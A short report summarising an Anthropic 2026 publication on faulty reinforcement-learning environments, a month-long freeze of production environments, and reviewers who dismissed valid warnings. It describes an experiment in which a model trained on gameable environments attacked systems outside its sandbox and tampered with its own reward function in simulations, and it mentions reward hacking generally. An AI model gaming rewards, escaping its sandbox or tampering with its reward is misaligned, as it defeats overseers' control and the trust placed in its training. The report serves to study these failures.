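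Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and gaming and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repair.

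To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had gamed or reviewers had found gameable. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

Automated checks alone did not keep faulty environments out of training. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.
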